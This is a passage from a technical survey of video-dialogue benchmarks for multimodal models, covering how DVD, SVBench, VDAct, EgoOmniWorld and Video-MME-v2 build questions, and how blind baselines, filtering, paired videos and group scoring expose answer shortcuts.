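| Model | Own earlier answers | Correct earlier answers | All turns, own earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 12.3% | 32.4% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.2% | 37.3% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.7% | 47.2% | 49.6% |

They conclude that earlier mistakes are an important source of difficulty. That is plausible, but the scores in the second column are chain-credited. Once the correct answers are in the history, no earlier mistakes can be penalised, so the score would rise even if the model gave the same answer to every dependent question. Scoring both conditions one turn at a time would show how much the correct history helped.

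The last column suggests that the real benefit may be much smaller than 20 points. With the correct history, all three models came within 2.5 points of their ordinary accuracy on all turns. If they were already answering these dependent questions at close to that rate, the correct history changed little except the scoring.

There is some sign that the stronger models, at least, answered dependent turns correctly after making a mistake earlier in the chain. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 49.5% of all dependent turns correctly but 47.8% of those with an episodic link, so its accuracy on turns with only answer links must have been above 49.5%. Its chain-credited score was 27.1%. Unless the turns with both types of link were extremely hard, a large share of its correct answers must have followed an earlier mistake.

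A model may answer correctly after a mistake by luck, since many questions have two or four options. It may also have legitimately looked at the video again. The model that called the anteater an otter still has the first question in its history, so when it is asked about "the target from T1", it can re-examine the mugshot and get it right. Or the question may have a shortcut that the judge and the experts missed, which is the only one of these explanations that is a fault in the benchmark.

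### The missing ablations

Testing the models without the parent turns would help distinguish these explanations, but Hu and colleagues do not report scores for any of the 25 models with either the parent turns or the video removed. Only one model and the reviewers carried out the necessity check, during construction. The check is good evidence that most of the questions depend on their parent turns, but it does not measure how often a different model could answer correctly without them. A newer model with more general knowledge might, for example, guess from the film's plot which character "the target" is.

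Three runs would fill most of the gap. The first would remove only the parent turns, and accuracy on dependent turns should then fall close to what a model can achieve by guessing. The second would remove only the video, so any score above chance would come from the wording, the options and the model's own earlier answers. The third, the dialogue equivalent of hiding each hop in turn, would remove one parent at a time from turns that have several, to show how many of the links a model needs.

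Replacing an earlier answer with a wrong one would also test whether a model uses it. If the suspect in the history is changed from the anteater to an otter and the model then looks for an otter, it is relying on the earlier answer. If it still looks for the anteater, it has probably gone back to the video. An assistant that corrects earlier mistakes in this way would be more useful than one that stays consistent with them, but chain crediting gives no credit for the correction.

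## Dialogues constructed to require the video and the earlier turns

The organisers of DSTC10 kept AVSD's dialogues and changed what systems received with them. Designers can also prevent shortcuts earlier by deciding how each question will depend on the video and other turns before they write it, as VideoMemBench's planner does. *DVD* (Le, Sankar and colleagues, 2021) had already gone further, using a program to generate the whole dialogue and compute every answer.

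### How DVD generates a dialogue

DVD takes its videos from CATER, a collection of computer-generated clips in which up to ten simple objects of varying shape, size, material and colour move around on a plane. Each object can slide, rotate or fly several times, and a cone can land on another object and hide it. DVD uses 10,996 of these videos, with about ten dialogues per video and ten questions per dialogue, or 1.1 million questions in all.

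CATER comes with a record of where each object is and what it is doing, which lets the generator work as follows.

1. It picks a stretch of the video that begins and ends where some object starts or stops moving, or where the video itself starts or ends.

2. It picks one of 26 question templates. Each template comes with a program made of small operations, such as finding when an object slides, keeping only the red objects, or counting. A question takes ten operations on average.

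3. It adds at least one link to an earlier turn.

4. It runs the program on the record to get the answer. For each template, it discards questions whose answers have become too common, so that the possible answers stay roughly balanced.

Le and colleagues keep a dialogue only if nine of its ten turns have a link, since the first has nothing to refer to. There are three kinds of link:

- A temporal relation ties the question to the stretch of video from the previous turn, by asking about the same stretch, an earlier one or a later one.
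- An object reference replaces a description with a pronoun, or with a phrase such as "the earlier mentioned red object" for something from further back.
- A topic transfer repeats the previous question with one change, which can be a different attribute, a different direction or a longer video. For the last of these, the system starts with a shortened clip and receives more footage as the dialogue goes on.

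### One generated exchange

In an example from Le and colleagues, the first question is about the colour of the medium-sized object in front of the small one, during the time before the large object first flies. The answer is yellow. The second question, "what about its material?", combines an object reference with a topic transfer, and the answer is rubber.

The third question asks for the shape of a stationary object to the right of "the aforementioned average object" ("average" means medium-sized) during the first slide of "the earlier mentioned small thing". The program has to do roughly the following:

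1. Look up the small object in a list of everything the dialogue has mentioned.
2. Find the start and end of its first slide.
3. Look up the medium-sized object in the same list.
4. Find the objects to its right during the slide, and keep the one that isn't moving.
5. Return that object's shape, which is a cube.

The fourth question, about the same stretch of video, is how many medium-sized cyan metal objects are behind the grey one, and the answer is one. The fifth is how many are to the left of the grey object, and the answer is none. The sixth is whether the cube flies more often than the medium-sized object slides, and the answer is yes. The system then receives more footage, and the seventh question is just "what about up until now?", to which the answer is no.

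Every turn after the first is linked to an earlier one, but not every reference needs the history. The first question refers to "the small thing", so the video presumably contains only one, and a system could identify it when answering the third question without the earlier turns. The reference to the medium-sized object needs the earlier turns, because the fourth answer reveals a second object of that size. By the sixth question, the dialogue has mentioned both, so "the earlier mentioned average object" seems ambiguous even with the history.

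### Redundant questions and unnecessary references

Le and colleagues tried to keep the dialogue history from simply containing the answer. At every turn, the generator checks questions against its list of objects and attributes from the dialogue and removes those that have become redundant. For example, if an earlier answer established that there is one red object, it removes "how many red rubber objects are there?" But earlier answers can still narrow the possibilities. If the history establishes that there are two red objects, a system can guess the number of red cubes more accurately.

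The dataset still has the opposite problem, because some references can be resolved from the video alone. Le and colleagues excluded such questions only when they analysed how accuracy varies with the distance between a reference and the turn it refers to. In that analysis, they dropped questions about "the earlier mentioned red object" if the video had only one red object. On the remaining questions about counting actions, accuracy varied erratically with distance, even for systems with the dialogue history. In a separate analysis of temporal relations, they excluded questions that would have the same answer if it were based on the wrong stretch of video.

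Both exclusions affect only those analyses. The overall scores still include linked questions that can be answered without the link, so the figure of nine linked turns out of ten overstates how many turns need their links, much as a nominal hop count can overstate how many hops a question needs.

### Why blind systems came close to sighted ones

Systems choose from 40 candidate answers and receive a reference history. The table shows their accuracy on all questions and on three kinds of question.

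| System | All | Counting actions | Counting objects | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random answer of the right type | 27.8% | 9.3% | 9.1% | 11.0% |
| Most common answer of the right type | 35.3% | 23.4% | 23.3% | 14.7% |
| Question only | 39.7% | 16.3% | 26.2% | 14.5% |
| Question, history | 45.8% | 28.2% | 38.6% | 17.4% |
| Best model, question, history, video | 51.1% | 38.8% | 39.9% | 21.3% |
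| People | 89.3% | 87.5% | 90.6% | not reported |

The blind system, which had the dialogue history but not the video, came within 5.3 points of the best model. The video accounts for only part of that gap, because the best model also had a different architecture. Adding the video to the blind system's architecture raised accuracy by at most 4.4 points.

Correcting for guessing lowers the blind scores. With chance at 27.8%, the corrected scores are about 16% for the question alone, 25% for the question and history together, 32% for the best model and 85% for people. The correction is rough because chance differs between question types.

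Some of the blind systems' success comes from biases that remained after the balancing. Only cones can hide other objects in CATER, so "cone" is a common answer to questions about shape, and always giving the most common shape is right 40.3% of the time instead of about 20%. A model can also learn regularities in CATER from the questions and answers, for example that spheres never rotate. Le and colleagues suggest that this may be why the question-only model scored 66.4% on whether an object exists, compared with 51.1% for always giving the most common answer.

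The links create another shortcut. Nearly three turns in ten involve a topic transfer, and Le and colleagues estimate that repeating the previous answer is right about half the time. The history also shows what kind of answer a short question needs. "How about left of it?" could call for a number or for a yes or no, and a system can't tell without the previous turn. So some of the 6.1 points that the history added reflect real dependence on the conversation, but a system could gain all of them without the video.

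But the gap between blind and sighted systems is probably small mainly because the video models of 2021 were weak. The question "what color is the cylinder?" contains no clue to the answer, and people answered 98.0% of the questions about attributes correctly. Yet the best model named the right colour only 21.3% of the time, 4 points more than the blind system.

The way Le and colleagues prepared the videos helps to explain this. They shrank each frame to 112 by 112 pixels and used a network trained to recognise human actions, with no further training on CATER. The network turned every 16 frames into a list of 2,048 numbers, in which the colour of one small object could easily get lost. Movement survived better, and the video added 10.6 points on counting actions but only 1.3 on counting objects.

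The small gap is therefore poor evidence that DVD's questions can be answered without the video. The 43.5-point gap between people and the blind system is more informative, and suggests that a large share of the questions do require the video. It is less clear whether they require the earlier turns, because no model was given the video and the question without the history. The evidence that they do is mostly how the generator builds the questions. Current models process video much better, so testing them with either the video or the history removed could settle both points.

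Le and colleagues warn that DVD is a diagnostic tool that should supplement human dialogues, not replace them. People rarely ask questions like how many "average cyan shiny things" are behind a grey object, and a system that does well on DVD's 26 templates may still misinterpret an ordinary follow-up question.

### Benchmarks with more natural dialogues

Later designers wanted questions that sound more like conversation, so they had to give up answers computed by a program. *SVBench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) and *EgoOmniWorld* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) use real recordings. VDAct, introduced in *A Video-grounded Dialogue Dataset and Metric for Event-driven Activities* (Imrattanatrai, Asada and colleagues, 2025), still uses simulated videos, but people wrote the dialogues.

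| Benchmark | Who writes the questions | Intended link between turns | Reported tests with an input removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVBench | GPT-4o drafts them and people revise them | Pronouns, and people, objects or events shared between clips | History removed, scores fell |
| VDAct | Pairs of crowd workers | Whatever arises in conversation | None |
| EgoOmniWorld | Language models | The last turn combines earlier facts with new evidence | Text-only runs to flag questions, no scores |

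#### SVBench

SVBench has 1,353 videos, mostly one to four minutes long, and 49,979 questions. To imitate a live stream, it has a system answer questions about each clip as the video plays. GPT-4o drafts a chain of five or six questions and answers for each clip. Annotators then revise the chain so that its questions connect, for instance by replacing the name of a person or object with "he" or "it".

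To link one clip's chain to the next, GPT-4 looks for people, objects or events that appear in both chains, and annotators rewrite a question in the later chain. Suppose one chain includes a question about how many people are on a field, and the next includes a question about how many red balls are there. The guidelines suggest changing the second question to whether there are more balls or more people. The new question is harder, but it names both things to count, so a system that remembers the video can answer it without remembering the conversation.

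Other suggested rewrites are questions about the purpose of an action or what would have happened without some object. Answering them takes more than naming what is on screen, but general knowledge may often be enough.

Yang and colleagues tested the models on the questions alone and with the earlier turns. GPT-4 scored the answers from 0 to 100 by how closely their meaning matched the reference answers. Adding the earlier turns raised GPT-4o's score from 45.4 to 60.7 and that of MovieChat, the weakest model, from 17.2 to 21.8.

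The annotators had replaced names with pronouns, so some gain was to be expected. But as on AVSD, facts and phrasing in the earlier answers may also have helped, and the comparison doesn't separate these benefits. The study didn't include a comparison without the video.

In a second test, a model that reaches a question linked to the next clip jumps ahead to the linked question 80% of the time. GPT-4o scored 58.2 overall in this test, compared with 66.3 when it answered every question in order. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of following a changing video. But jumping ahead also skips turns that would have added to the history, and it leads to more of the questions that annotators had deliberately made harder.

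For MT-Video-Bench, Pan and colleagues studied the effect of the dialogue context and compared questions about a single scene with questions that span several. They also varied the number and resolution of the frames, but this does not show whether a system needs the video at all.

Each dialogue in *SCVBench* leads through easier sub-questions to a hard final question about the order of events in a story. The benchmark has 1,253 final questions about 925 videos. The earlier turns are meant to help, but they may not be necessary, since a system that has followed the story could work out the order from the video alone.

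#### VDAct

The videos in VDAct show a simulated person doing two to five household activities in a row, and last about four minutes on average. One worker, who has only an unordered list of the activities, asks questions, and a second worker, who has watched the video, answers them. Three pairs of workers discussed each of the 1,000 videos, producing 3,000 dialogues with about 30,000 questions.

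This is close to how Alamri and colleagues collected AVSD, but with longer videos and more questions about the order of events. In a sample of 60 dialogues, questions that refer to earlier turns were among the most common types. Like pronoun counts, their frequency doesn't show that a system needs those turns.

Free conversation also produces questions that are easy to guess. In one dialogue, a man slides off a chair, and the investigator asks whether he recovers and carries on. A fine-tuned model replied "Yes, he does" and got full marks from human raters. A system without the video would probably have given the same answer, since these conversations are about a series of activities.

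Imrattanatrai and colleagues found that their best fine-tuned model scored 39% on yes/no questions and 29.5% on the rest. They suggest that it did relatively well on questions about quantities because the answer is often one or two. All the models in their main comparison received at least eight frames, so it isn't clear how much of the score a model could match without the video.

The scoring may create a further shortcut by rewarding replies that a system could give without looking at the video. A language model judges each answer using the dialogue history and a written summary of the video, which brings its scores closer to human ratings than those of earlier methods. But in one case, the reference answer identified a picture on a wall as the Mona Lisa, and the model being tested replied that it could not tell. The judge gave this reply full marks because the summary didn't identify the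 picture either.

#### EgoOmniWorld

The videos in EgoOmniWorld come from cameras that people wore during everyday activities such as cooking or repairing a bicycle. Most of its 24,166 items are single questions, but 4,333 are dialogues of two to four turns. In later turns, the dialogue history given to a model contains the model's own earlier answers.

Language models first describe each action in a video, including its goal, its result and how the wearer reacted. They then look for connections between different parts of the activity, where something carries over from one part to another, such as an instruction, a failed attempt or an unfinished task. A shared object alone does not count as a connection. The models write questions only after finding these connections.

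Chen and colleagues require the last turn of a dialogue to combine information from earlier turns with new evidence from the video. They exclude a dialogue if a system could get the final answer from the earlier textual answers alone. Suppose a video shows a man watering his fern until the pot overflows and then fetching a cloth, and an earlier answer mentions the overflow. "Why is the floor wet?" would break the rule, because that answer already explains it. "What does he do about the water on the floor?" would be acceptable if the earlier turns haven't mentioned him fetching the cloth.

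This prevents a system from copying the final answer out of the history, a shortcut that AVSD left open, but it does not make the earlier turns necessary. A system with the whole clip and no history could see the pot overflow and the man fetch a cloth, and then answer the second question. Chen and colleagues' instructions require the final answer to depend on earlier and later evidence, but the earlier evidence is in the video as well as in the conversation.

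How well the rule works also depends on how it is checked. A language model applies it using the dialogue and the written observations, without the video. This check may catch an earlier answer that contains the final one, but it can easily miss a final answer that is easy to guess. Chen and colleagues therefore also had a model answer questions from text alone, and flagged those whose answers it could mostly infer from the wording, the history or repeated templates. They give no accuracy for these runs, so the size of the remaining shortcut is unknown.

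The published scores are one reason to want that figure. Ten of the eleven models tested without extra training did better on questions that connect several events than on questions about a single state or action. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 66.4% on the first kind and 54.7% on the second. The connected questions might be easier because earlier turns help, or because people's reasons and reactions are easy to guess.

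On questions about the wearer's intentions, the small model Qwen2.5-Omni-7B matched Gemini at 82.1%, although it was 25 points behind overall. Either general knowledge or chance could explain the match. All the scores in this category are multiples of 1/28, so it seems to contain only 28 questions.

Chen and colleagues also keep standalone versions of a dialogue's questions when these are available. Each has the same answer and supporting evidence as the original but makes sense without the conversation. These are the complete questions needed to measure dependence and conversational cost, and Sun and colleagues used similar ones for ReTurn. Chen and colleagues say the standalone versions make controlled comparisons possible but do not report any.

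### When removing an input gives a misleading result

If removal tests were added to these benchmarks, the answers themselves would also need to be examined. *OmniAssistBench* (2026), a benchmark of assistant-style tasks with video and sound, includes runs without the frames and others without the audio. For models that already struggled to combine the two, removing the audio barely changed the overall score, mostly because they exchanged one wrong answer for another. As with colour in DVD, the small drop is weak evidence of whether the questions need the input.

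Removing an input can also raise a model's score for reasons unrelated to the question. In a multi-turn task where the user gives an instruction only at the start, models given the full audio tended to mistake background speech for a new instruction and stop following the original one. Models given the video also tended to answer with a timestamp and a description, which lost marks because it didn't sound like speech. A model could therefore score higher without the video even if it had understood the video correctly.

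## Filtering questions and pairing videos after collection

Designers can also remove shortcuts from questions they already have. They can delete the questions that a model answers without the video, match each video with a similar one for which the same question has a different answer, or change how they score related questions. Most of this work concerns standalone questions, and the methods need some changes to suit dialogue.

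### Lucky guesses in a blind filter

A blind filter follows a simple procedure.

1. One or more models answer each question from its wording and options, without the video.
2. The designers compare these answers with the correct one.
3. If enough of the models' answers are correct, the designers delete the question.
4. The remaining questions go to human reviewers or straight into the benchmark.

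Benchmarks differ in how many correct answers it takes to remove a question. *DataVista* (2026), a benchmark about videos that present data, had Gemini 3 Flash answer each question once and removed the question if the answer was correct. Zhang and colleagues applied the same rule to training data, where losing good questions matters less. *CapMem* (2026), which tests memory of first-person videos, removed a question only if at least three of four models answered it correctly.

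Suppose a question has four options and its text gives no clue to the answer. A model that guesses at random is still right a quarter of the time. If four models guess independently and any correct guess removes the question, the chance of removal is

1 − (3/4)⁴ = 68%.

That filter would discard about two thirds of the sound questions. Removing a question only when all four models answer it correctly would discard (1/4)⁴, or 0.4%, of the sound questions, but would miss many flawed ones. The table shows the chance of removing a sound question, a question whose text rules out two of the four options, and a question that a blind model answers correctly 90% of the time.

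| Rule for removal | Sound question | Two options ruled out | Nearly given away |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, correct | 25% | 50% | 90% |
| Any of four correct | 68% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| At least three of four correct | 5% | 31% | 95% |
| All four correct | 0.4% | 6% | 66% |
| All of five correct | 0.1% | 3% | 59% |

Requiring three of four looks like a good compromise. Having more answer options per question also helps, since the "any of four" rule removes 94% of sound questions when there are two options but 41% when there are eight.

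But real models do not guess independently. Models trained on similar text often choose the same option, and if all four always agreed, every rule in the table would remove 25% of the sound questions. Some of this agreement comes from the position of the options. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Video-Index* that reordering the options changed Qwen3-VL-8B's answer to 37% of the questions in a typical benchmark, even with the video. Repeating the test with shuffled options, as *DementiaCare-Bench* does five times, exposes answers that depend on position, but not guesses based on content. A model that associates watering cans with green will choose "green" in all five runs, and the filter will remove the question if the can in the video is green.

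Deleting such questions also creates a new clue. If the filter uses one model and one attempt, the model's answer is wrong on every remaining question. Anyone who knows this can rule out that answer and score 33% by guessing among the other three options.

The share of questions that a filter removes is a poor measure of how many had shortcuts, because models also guess some answers correctly. Song and colleagues screened 381,614 multiple-choice questions from 112 video benchmarks and kept only those that small models answered wrongly in all five attempts. Qwen3-VL-8B tried each question with the text, with the options alone and with one frame, and Qwen3-VL-2B tried it with 32 frames in order and shuffled. This removed 76% of the distinct questions. Five independent guesses among four options would also remove about 76% of sound questions (1 − (3/4)⁵). The exact match is a coincidence, because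 the number of options varies and the attempts are not independent, but luck could account for a large part of the removals.

### Training a blind model on the test set

An ordinary blind filter can miss patterns that a model would learn only from the benchmark's other questions. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set" to Expose Exploitable Non-Visual Shortcuts*, look for these patterns by training a blind model on the test questions.

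1. They divide the questions at random into five parts, called folds.
2. They train Qwen2-7B, a text-only model, on the questions, options and correct answers in four of the folds.
3. The trained model answers the questions in the fifth. Its score on a multiple-choice question is the probability it gives to the correct option, and its score on a numerical question depends on how close its answer is.
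4. They repeat this with a fresh copy of the model until every fold has had its turn as the test.

Each copy of the model answers only questions it did not train on, so a high score must come from patterns that questions share. The table compares the scores with those of the same model before training. VSI-Bench has questions about the layout of rooms in videos, and CV-Bench covers counts, positions and distances in images. MMStar consists of image questions that its designers had already filtered with blind models.

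| Benchmark | Qwen2-7B before training | After training on other folds | GPT-4o, blind accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 44.8% |
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 34.0% (multiple-choice only) |
| Video-MME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 46.6% |
| MMMU (multiple-choice) | 34.2 | 33.6 | 52.3% |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | not reported |

On MMMU, GPT-4o did well without the images, but training on other questions did not help Qwen2-7B, so the shortcut seems to be general knowledge. VSI-Bench shows the opposite pattern, because its designers generated most of its questions from templates and the answers are often predictable. More than half of its counting questions have the answer "2". It also asks for object sizes, and the dishwashers in its rooms average 90 cm with a standard deviation of only 3 cm. A simple statistical model that relied almost entirely on the average size of each kind of object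 scored 61.4% on the size questions.

A model that has not trained on the test answers may still have learned the patterns from other questions written with the same templates. Brown and colleagues used VSI-Bench's templates to write 10,000 questions about other rooms, and trained the video model LLaVA-Video-7B on them. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it.

#### Removing the predictable questions

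Brown and colleagues also give a pruning procedure. It scores every question as above, removes a batch of the most predictable ones, and retrains the blind model on the rest, because removing some questions changes how predictable the others are. It stops after a set number of removals or when no remaining question is predictable enough to remove.

For the version of VSI-Bench they released, they instead wrote rules by hand for each type of question, such as removing objects whose size is close to the average for their kind. The rules removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions. The next table shows how pruning changed the gap between sighted and blind scores for the LLaVA-Video-7B model trained on the extra questions.

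| Questions | With video | Blind | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| 54% removed by hand-written rules | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |
| 54% removed automatically, within each question type | not reported | not reported | 14.1 to 14.7 |
| 54% removed at random | not reported | not reported | 12.2 to 12.4 |

The random removals are a useful control, since they show that the gap widened because of which questions the rules removed. Still, removing more than half of the benchmark widened the gap by only 4.3 points. The gap widened by 6.8 points for Cambrian-S, a model specialised in spatial questions, but by at most 2.2 points for the five other models. On MMMU, removing 100 questions changed one model's gap from 6.7 to 7.5 points, well within the range that random removal produced.

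Pruning can also create new patterns. If the only dishwashers left are unusually large or small, a model can learn not to guess the average size. Brown and colleagues acknowledge this risk but did not repeat the test on the pruned version.

### Pairs of similar videos

Pairing videos makes a language prior useless while keeping the question. *A Shortcut-aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* (Krojer, Komeili and colleagues, 2025) matches each video with a very similar one for which the same question has the opposite answer. A model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both. The benchmark has 55,000 examples from nine existing sources, including first-person video, robot recordings and tests of intuitive physics.

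In one of two nearly identical clips, a man puts a watering can on a windowsill, and in the other he takes it off. The question for each clip is whether he puts it down or picks it up. A model that guesses separately for each clip has a 25% chance (1/2 × 1/2) of getting both right. A blind model that gives the same answer for both clips always gets one wrong, so it scores zero on the pair.

The best open model scored 40.2% and people scored 92.9%. The model may have understood fewer than 40% of the pairs, because it could have gotten some right by luck. If it guessed separately on both clips whenever it did not know, it knew the answer for only (4 × 0.402 − 1)/3, or 20%, of the pairs. If it instead gave the same answer to both clips in those cases, it gained nothing by luck and knew the answer for 40%. The share of pairs where the model gave identical answers would help to tell these cases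 apart.

Pairing doesn't by itself require a model to follow events. Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard* for the benchmark says that the pairing was automatic, and two similar videos may still differ in something visible in one frame. *TimeBlind* (2026) addresses this with pairs that have the same static content and differ only in how events unfold. Its questions also come in complementary forms to cancel out language priors. The best of more than 20 models distinguished both videos in 48.2% of cases, compared with 98.2% for people. TVBench applies a similar idea within a single video through its balanced options.

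### Groups of questions in Video-MME-v2

Requiring several correct answers also makes guessing less useful when the questions are different. *Video-MME-v2* (Fu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) has four related questions for each of 800 videos, with eight options per question. These groups of four questions are of two kinds.

In a consistency group, the questions test one ability in different ways. For example, they may cover the order of exercises in a fitness video and the order of movements within one exercise. A model that answers N of the four questions correctly scores (N/4)², so one correct answer earns 6.25% of the credit and three earn 56.25%. In a coherence group, the questions lead step by step to a conclusion. For a character who fakes his death, they cover the apparent evidence of death, the details that contradict it, the purpose of the deception and the conclusion. Only the correct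 answers before the first mistake count, which resembles VideoMemBench's chain crediting.

If a model answers each question correctly with probability p, independently of the others, its average score on consistency groups is

p² + p(1 − p)/4.

For random guessing among eight options, this formula gives 4.3%, compared with an ordinary accuracy of 12.5%, so the rule does reduce the reward for luck. Even without any special inconsistency, the formula predicts nearly the same difference between accuracy and the group-based score that Fu and colleagues report. They interpret this difference as a sign that models answer related questions inconsistently. These results are with subtitles or sound.

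| Respondent | Accuracy on all questions | Score the formula predicts | Actual score on consistency groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.9% | 91.3 | 91.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.1% | 49.3 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5 | 55.6% | 37.1 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, with reasoning | 49.6% | 30.9 | 31.5 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 24.0% | 10.3 | 9.9 |

The prediction is approximate because the accuracies also include coherence groups. But a model's accuracy still predicts its consistency score to within about two points, so the new score adds little information about these models.

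Fu and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro without the video to find and remove questions that could be answered from the text alone, and retested every question they changed. Their results tables compare models with and without subtitles or sound but include no scores without the video. Song and colleagues later tested a sample of 300 questions without the video and measured an accuracy of 29.3%, where chance was 12.7%. This is higher than LLaVA-Video-7B's accuracy with the video and subtitles, and corrected for guessing it is about 19%. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) also reports accuracy without the video, at 13.9 points above chance. With the question removed as well, leaving only the options, accuracy fell to about chance.

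### Side effects of filtering

The results for Video-MME-v2 show that a filter may not stop other models from using a shortcut. Video-Index shows this more clearly. The final benchmark consists of the 840 hardest questions that Song and colleagues could verify after screening. Without the video, Qwen3-VL-8B, which they used for much of the screening, scored 1.4%, far below chance, while Claude Opus 5 scored 21.3%. With the video, they scored 9.5% and 56.8%. Part of the gap between the models comes from the selection, which removed questions Qwen3-VL-8B could answer, so the scores are not a fair comparison. Song and colleagues exclude Qwen3-VL-8B when they check whether Video-Index ranks models as other benchmarks do.

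Using several kinds of model in the filter helps, and so does keeping one model out of it. *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence* (2026), a study of questions about traffic videos, kept LLaVA-OneVision out of every filter and used it only to evaluate the result. Designers also need to repeat the test as models improve.

Filtering can change what a benchmark tests. Brown and colleagues' rules removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones, so scores on the old and new versions are not comparable. Removing the same share of each question type keeps the mix of types the same, at least for the types that designers have labelled, but it doesn't determine which questions to remove within a type. When Brown and colleagues' language model and their simpler statistical model each selected 200 questions for removal, only about 19 questions were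 selected by both. Brown and colleagues conclude that there is no single correct pruned set.

A filter can also raise the share of mislabelled questions. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have the wrong answer marked as correct. Models that work out the real answer to these questions will be scored as wrong, so the filter tends to keep them. If it removes 70% of the correctly labelled questions and 20% of the mislabelled ones, 285 correctly labelled and 40 mislabelled questions remain, and the share of errors rises from 5% to 12%.

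The obvious remedy is to check the questions that survive filtering. Song and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 verify the answers against up to 512 frames, which probably removed many errors. However, they also tested Claude Opus 5 on the benchmark, which gave it an advantage if the check favoured questions where it agreed with the label. People scored only 55.0% on Video-Index, below the best systems. The questions may be very hard, but a score that low is a good reason to have people check the labels as well.

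Finally, filtering removes easy questions that people really ask, as does excluding static questions. Video-Index also removed questions that a small model answered from 32 frames in the right order, even though using the video is not a shortcut.

*DementiaCare-Bench* keeps the questions that its reference model can answer without frames and reports them separately. *Diagnosing and Correcting Bias in MLLM for Long Video Understanding* (2026) uses misleading clues instead. Each of its 320 questions has a wrong option that looks plausible from the question alone or from a short clip, but that the full video rules out. A model that picks this option has probably relied on partial information, so the error is better evidence of how the model answers than an ordinary wrong answer would be.

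### Applying these methods to dialogue

In a dialogue, deleting one turn can make later turns impossible to understand. If "What does he water the fern with?" is deleted because a blind model guessed the answer, nobody can tell what "it" means in "Where does he leave it?" Rewriting the later question to name the watering can would fix the reference but remove the dependence on the earlier turn. Deleting every dialogue with a flagged turn would waste a lot of data. If the filter flags 25% of sound questions because the blind model guessed them by luck, only 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%, of ten-turn dialogues would survive.

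It seems better to leave flagged turns in the dialogue but exclude them from the main score. Later questions would still make sense, and designers could score the flagged turns separately. This works best when the dialogue history contains reference answers. If it contains the model's own answers, a mistake on an unscored turn could still affect later answers.

The filter also has to distinguish between two ways of answering without the video. If a model can answer from the question alone, the turn tests neither vision nor memory. But if it also needs the earlier turns, the question may be a good test of memory, such as "What was the first thing I asked about?" A blind filter that receives the history would remove these memory questions along with those that earlier answers give away by accident.

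*MemLens* (2026), a benchmark about long conversations that include images, comes close to this kind of filtering. A text-only judge reads the conversation and rejects any question it can answer without the images. The filter applies to questions about a conversation, not to turns that later turns depend on. The judge is also told to keep a question if it can only make "an educated guess", so guessable questions can remain. *MemLens* is therefore wrong to claim that the filter guarantees a text-only model cannot solve the benchmark.

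For video dialogue, Chen and colleagues flagged questions in EgoOmniWorld after running models on the text alone, and VideoMemBench's pipeline rewrites faulty turns while it builds a dialogue. No video dialogue benchmark seems to have filtered finished turns and reported blind scores before and after filtering.

Training on the test set should be easier to apply to dialogue, as long as all the dialogues about one video stay in the same fold. Otherwise, the blind model could learn that the can is red from one turn and use that to answer another. Brown and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem in VSI-Bench, where their simpler statistical model's score fell from 43.0 to 38.8 when they kept all the questions about a scene in the same fold.

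Pairing videos needs more care in dialogue, because the history can reveal which of the two videos the question is about. The earlier turns therefore have to be true of both. Designers could also pair histories, so that the same question about the same video has different answers depending on the earlier turns.

Combining the two kinds of pair would test both inputs at once. Suppose two videos show the man leaving a watering can and an umbrella, with the objects' places swapped in the second video. The earlier turn mentions one of the objects without saying where it ends up, and the question is always "Where does he leave it?"

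| | Earlier turn about the can | Earlier turn about the umbrella |
|---|---|---|
| First video | On the windowsill | By the door |
| Second video | By the door | On the windowsill |

If each question has two options and a model gets credit only when all four answers are correct, random guessing scores 1/16, or about 6%. A model that ignores the video can't earn credit, because it gives the same answer throughout each column. Neither can a model that ignores the history, since its answer is the same throughout each row. Such sets would be hard to find in recordings of everyday life, but a program like DVD's could generate them.
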